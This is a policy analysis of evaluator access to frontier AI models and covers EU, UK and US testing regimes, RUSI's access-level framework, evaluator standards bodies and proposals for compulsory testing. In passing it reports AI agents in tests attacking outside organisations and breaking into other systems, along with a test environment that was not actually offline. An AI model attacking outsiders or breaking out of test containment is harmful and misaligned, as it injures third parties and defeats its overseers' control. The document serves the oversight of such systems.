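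The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. If an evaluator asks to fine-tune a model and the developer allows only prompting, each could claim that the Code supports its position. Researchers designed the AL1 to AL3 scale partly to clarify what the Code's wording means in practice, but the scale has no official status. The AI Office could settle what counts as appropriate by publishing what it will accept, or by rejecting a company's risk assessment because the evaluators had too little access.

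Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. They must still comply with the Act, but they have made no promise about outside evaluators.

### Britain has to ask

AISI is probably the best-funded government testing body in the world, but it has no power to make a company submit a model. Developers voluntarily let it test their models before release, and in September 2026 the US government asked two developers to stop.

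*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and was offering it only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

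A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That explanation was not about how safely AISI ran its tests, although agents in one of them had attacked outsiders two months earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. But AISI later published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so at least some access seems to have resumed.

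British policy has concentrated on building up a profession of evaluators. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 under Keir Starmer, gave three reasons why evaluators struggle to get information: commercial secrecy, worries about security and privacy, and the lack of established practices for sharing it. The government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and work out what information evaluators need. The roadmap covers AI systems in general, so it applies to a firm that audits a bank's lending software as well as to one that tests frontier models. Andy Burnham had become prime minister by September 2026, and his government may take a different approach.

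Whether Britain should legislate is an older argument. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but AISI still relies on the companies' agreement. In October, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

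A legal power to demand access would have strengthened AISI's position in September, but might not have got it access to the model. A law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there. Under a broader law, Anthropic would have faced a British demand for access and an American request to refuse it. This is a good argument for an international agreement, though that would need American support.

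### Voluntary tests and a binding ban in the US

Federal testing in the US is also voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show some of their models to the government first.

The order told agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

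An agency that got the full 30 days would have about 21 working days, roughly the minimum recommended for AL1. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so the agency could get only a few days. The order also does not specify whether the agency may examine the model's internals or only send prompts.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. That was days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The official who announced the framework gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House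 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Evaluators outside government therefore could not check whether it affected them.

The arrangement also creates some of the risks RUSI associated with private evaluators. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies that take part may get closer help from security agencies, but may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. RUSI's matrix could help an agency decide how much of this information it needs, even though Hurel and colleagues left government testing out of their study.

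The government was much less hesitant about taking access away. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a binding export control directive that ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its employees. According to RUSI's commentary, the government cited national security, and it and Anthropic disagreed over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because cutting off only foreign nationals would have been difficult.

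Taken literally, the directive shut out British evaluators and any foreign staff at American ones. The government must have lifted it or made an exception by 25 July, when AISI began its test of Mythos 5. That month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISSI, the main civilian testing body, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The "SI" in its current name stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent body, NIST, also uses "SI" in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance that is open for comment until 22 February. Outsiders can comment on CAISSI's methods through the draft, but they can no longer read its reports on particular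 models.

ABC News reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and the centre would not necessarily be a better evaluator if it had more money but less freedom to publish.

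The administration's demands on developers have become somewhat firmer since the summer. In September, Trump asked them to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. On 9 October, his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's report mentions no penalty for failing to do so.

At the state level, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators had taken part in their risk assessments, but did not require them to use any. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI itself ran the test involved, so the case will not directly settle what a developer owes an evaluator. But if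 California wins, developers and evaluators would have a stronger financial reason to agree before a test on who must contain the model.

### Is access becoming a national security decision?

In RUSI's June commentary, Hurel described the executive order and the export directive as signs of "securitisation". In security studies, this means presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure.

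Companies were restricting access on security grounds well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, partly because it feared people would use the technology for disinformation. Hurel complains that companies are still experimenting with their own rules seven years later, and that governments have now added theirs.

She expects three kinds of harm. The first is fragmentation, because each company and government sets its own tiers and may not publish the criteria. The second is exclusion. Countries that can lose access overnight will put more effort into building their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. The third, which she considers the most serious, is capture, in which a company that negotiates alone lets the government shape what it offers and to whom. Being a "trusted partner" can bring contracts, so the company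 has a commercial reason to comply.

Hurel does not object to government access in itself. The EU also claims a right to examine models, but under a published law, while the American threshold is classified. She argues that terms such as "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels, because they do not specify what a tester can do with the model.

The dispute over AISI three months later fits her argument well. The institute lost access because of a decision in Washington that had no evident connection to its ability to test. The October reversal shows that such decisions can also be undone quickly, but that does little to help an evaluator plan a month's work.

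Governments have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills the agency worries about most. Hurel accepts that some processes will be classified, but thinks governments could still standardise or jointly develop them. A government could, for example, publish the length and depth of its access while keeping the test questions secret.

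Her claim that shared standards would help companies resist political pressure is weaker. She concedes that the standards would not remove that pressure, and an agreed definition of AL2 probably would not have stopped Lutnick's letter. It might have made it easier to argue that the order was disproportionate, for instance because the government could have dealt with the jailbreak without cutting off evaluators.

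### RUSI's three pillars

Hurel and colleagues had already set out a plan for shared rules in May. They divide it into three "pillars":

- Common terms: developers, evaluators and governments would adopt the same access levels, whether AL1 to AL3 or something else, and state which tests need which level.
- Shared practice: they would agree on how to grant, secure, monitor and revoke access. Evaluators would ask only for what a test requires, and developers would make it technically difficult to take more.
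- Feedback: they would collect data on real threats, share information about incidents and revise the risk matrix.

Common terms should be the easiest to achieve, since adopting them takes little effort and does not commit anyone to granting more access. They would also prevent some misunderstandings, such as an evaluator and a developer agreeing to "grey-box access" when only one of them thinks it includes fine-tuning.

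Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to work with cybersecurity specialists, and to agree with developers in advance on how both will handle a breach or the discovery of a dangerous ability in a model.

For feedback, they point to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content. A similar arrangement could have helped in the summer of 2026, when one evaluator discovered that its supposedly offline tests had an internet connection. The evaluator could have used it to warn others to check their tests. But evaluation incidents, unlike terrorist content posted by outsiders, often expose mistakes by the company reporting them. Companies may be slower to tell rivals about these mistakes, particularly if a regulator or a state attorney general might read the report.

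The plan names no lead organisation and sets no deadlines or penalties. In June, Hurel suggested starting with minimum rules on disclosure, a shared vocabulary and published criteria for government reviews, then adding formal standards later. According to RUSI, participants at the launch event also concluded that a shared framework should come before a definitive regulatory model. This order makes sense while experts still disagree about what good access looks like, but it lets developers, who have little reason to hurry, set their own terms in the meantime.

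### Who is writing the standards?

Several groups with different interests are working on parts of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, lets each company decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

In late 2025, METR, Transluce and other research groups launched the AI Evaluator Forum, along with AEF-1, a proposed standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators could use it to refuse work on poor terms, which is hard to do alone when a developer can hire someone else.

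AVERI is concerned with auditing whole companies as well as individual models. It helped develop four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. These levels describe how far outsiders can rely on an evaluator's conclusion, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator can see and do. An evaluator given white-box access for one week might still be unable to offer much assurance.

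Governments coordinate through a network launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia as founding members. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created their own institutes. Government testers can bring classified knowledge that private companies lack, but developers could face overlapping tests and conflicting standards if every country writes its own.

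Hurel and colleagues see the same danger and want frameworks to be compatible across borders. In practice, several governments might accept a single security check of an evaluator, so that a small organisation does not have to fill in four different questionnaires before starting work. Governments would probably find this harder to agree on than common terms, because each would have to trust another's vetting of people who get access to a strategically important model.

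It is unclear whether any organisation has adopted RUSI's framework. Hurel promotes the matrix and the controls in the June commentary but doesn't name any organisation that has adopted them, and Executive Order 14409 does not use the access levels. A developer could also write the controls into its contracts without announcing it publicly.

### Amodei's plan for compulsory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies like his. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general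 pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing an established company of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors.

Sacks has a point about incentives. Anthropic already has METR's staff working inside the company, so a legal requirement to admit evaluators would change less for it than for a smaller rival. Legislators could reduce that advantage by applying the law only above a certain level of capability or spending, or by funding the tests through a revenue-based levy. But Amodei's motives do not determine whether compulsory testing would make models safer.

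If companies could still pick their own evaluators, they could comply with the law while avoiding the most demanding ones. A regulator, or a body like the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could assign evaluators instead. Developers would then have to admit people they had not chosen, and would have good reason to insist on strict and uniform security rules for them. RUSI's list of controls could be a starting point for those rules, but it is organised around access to a model and does not fully cover what evaluators working inside a company may also see or overhear, such as other teams' research and product plans.
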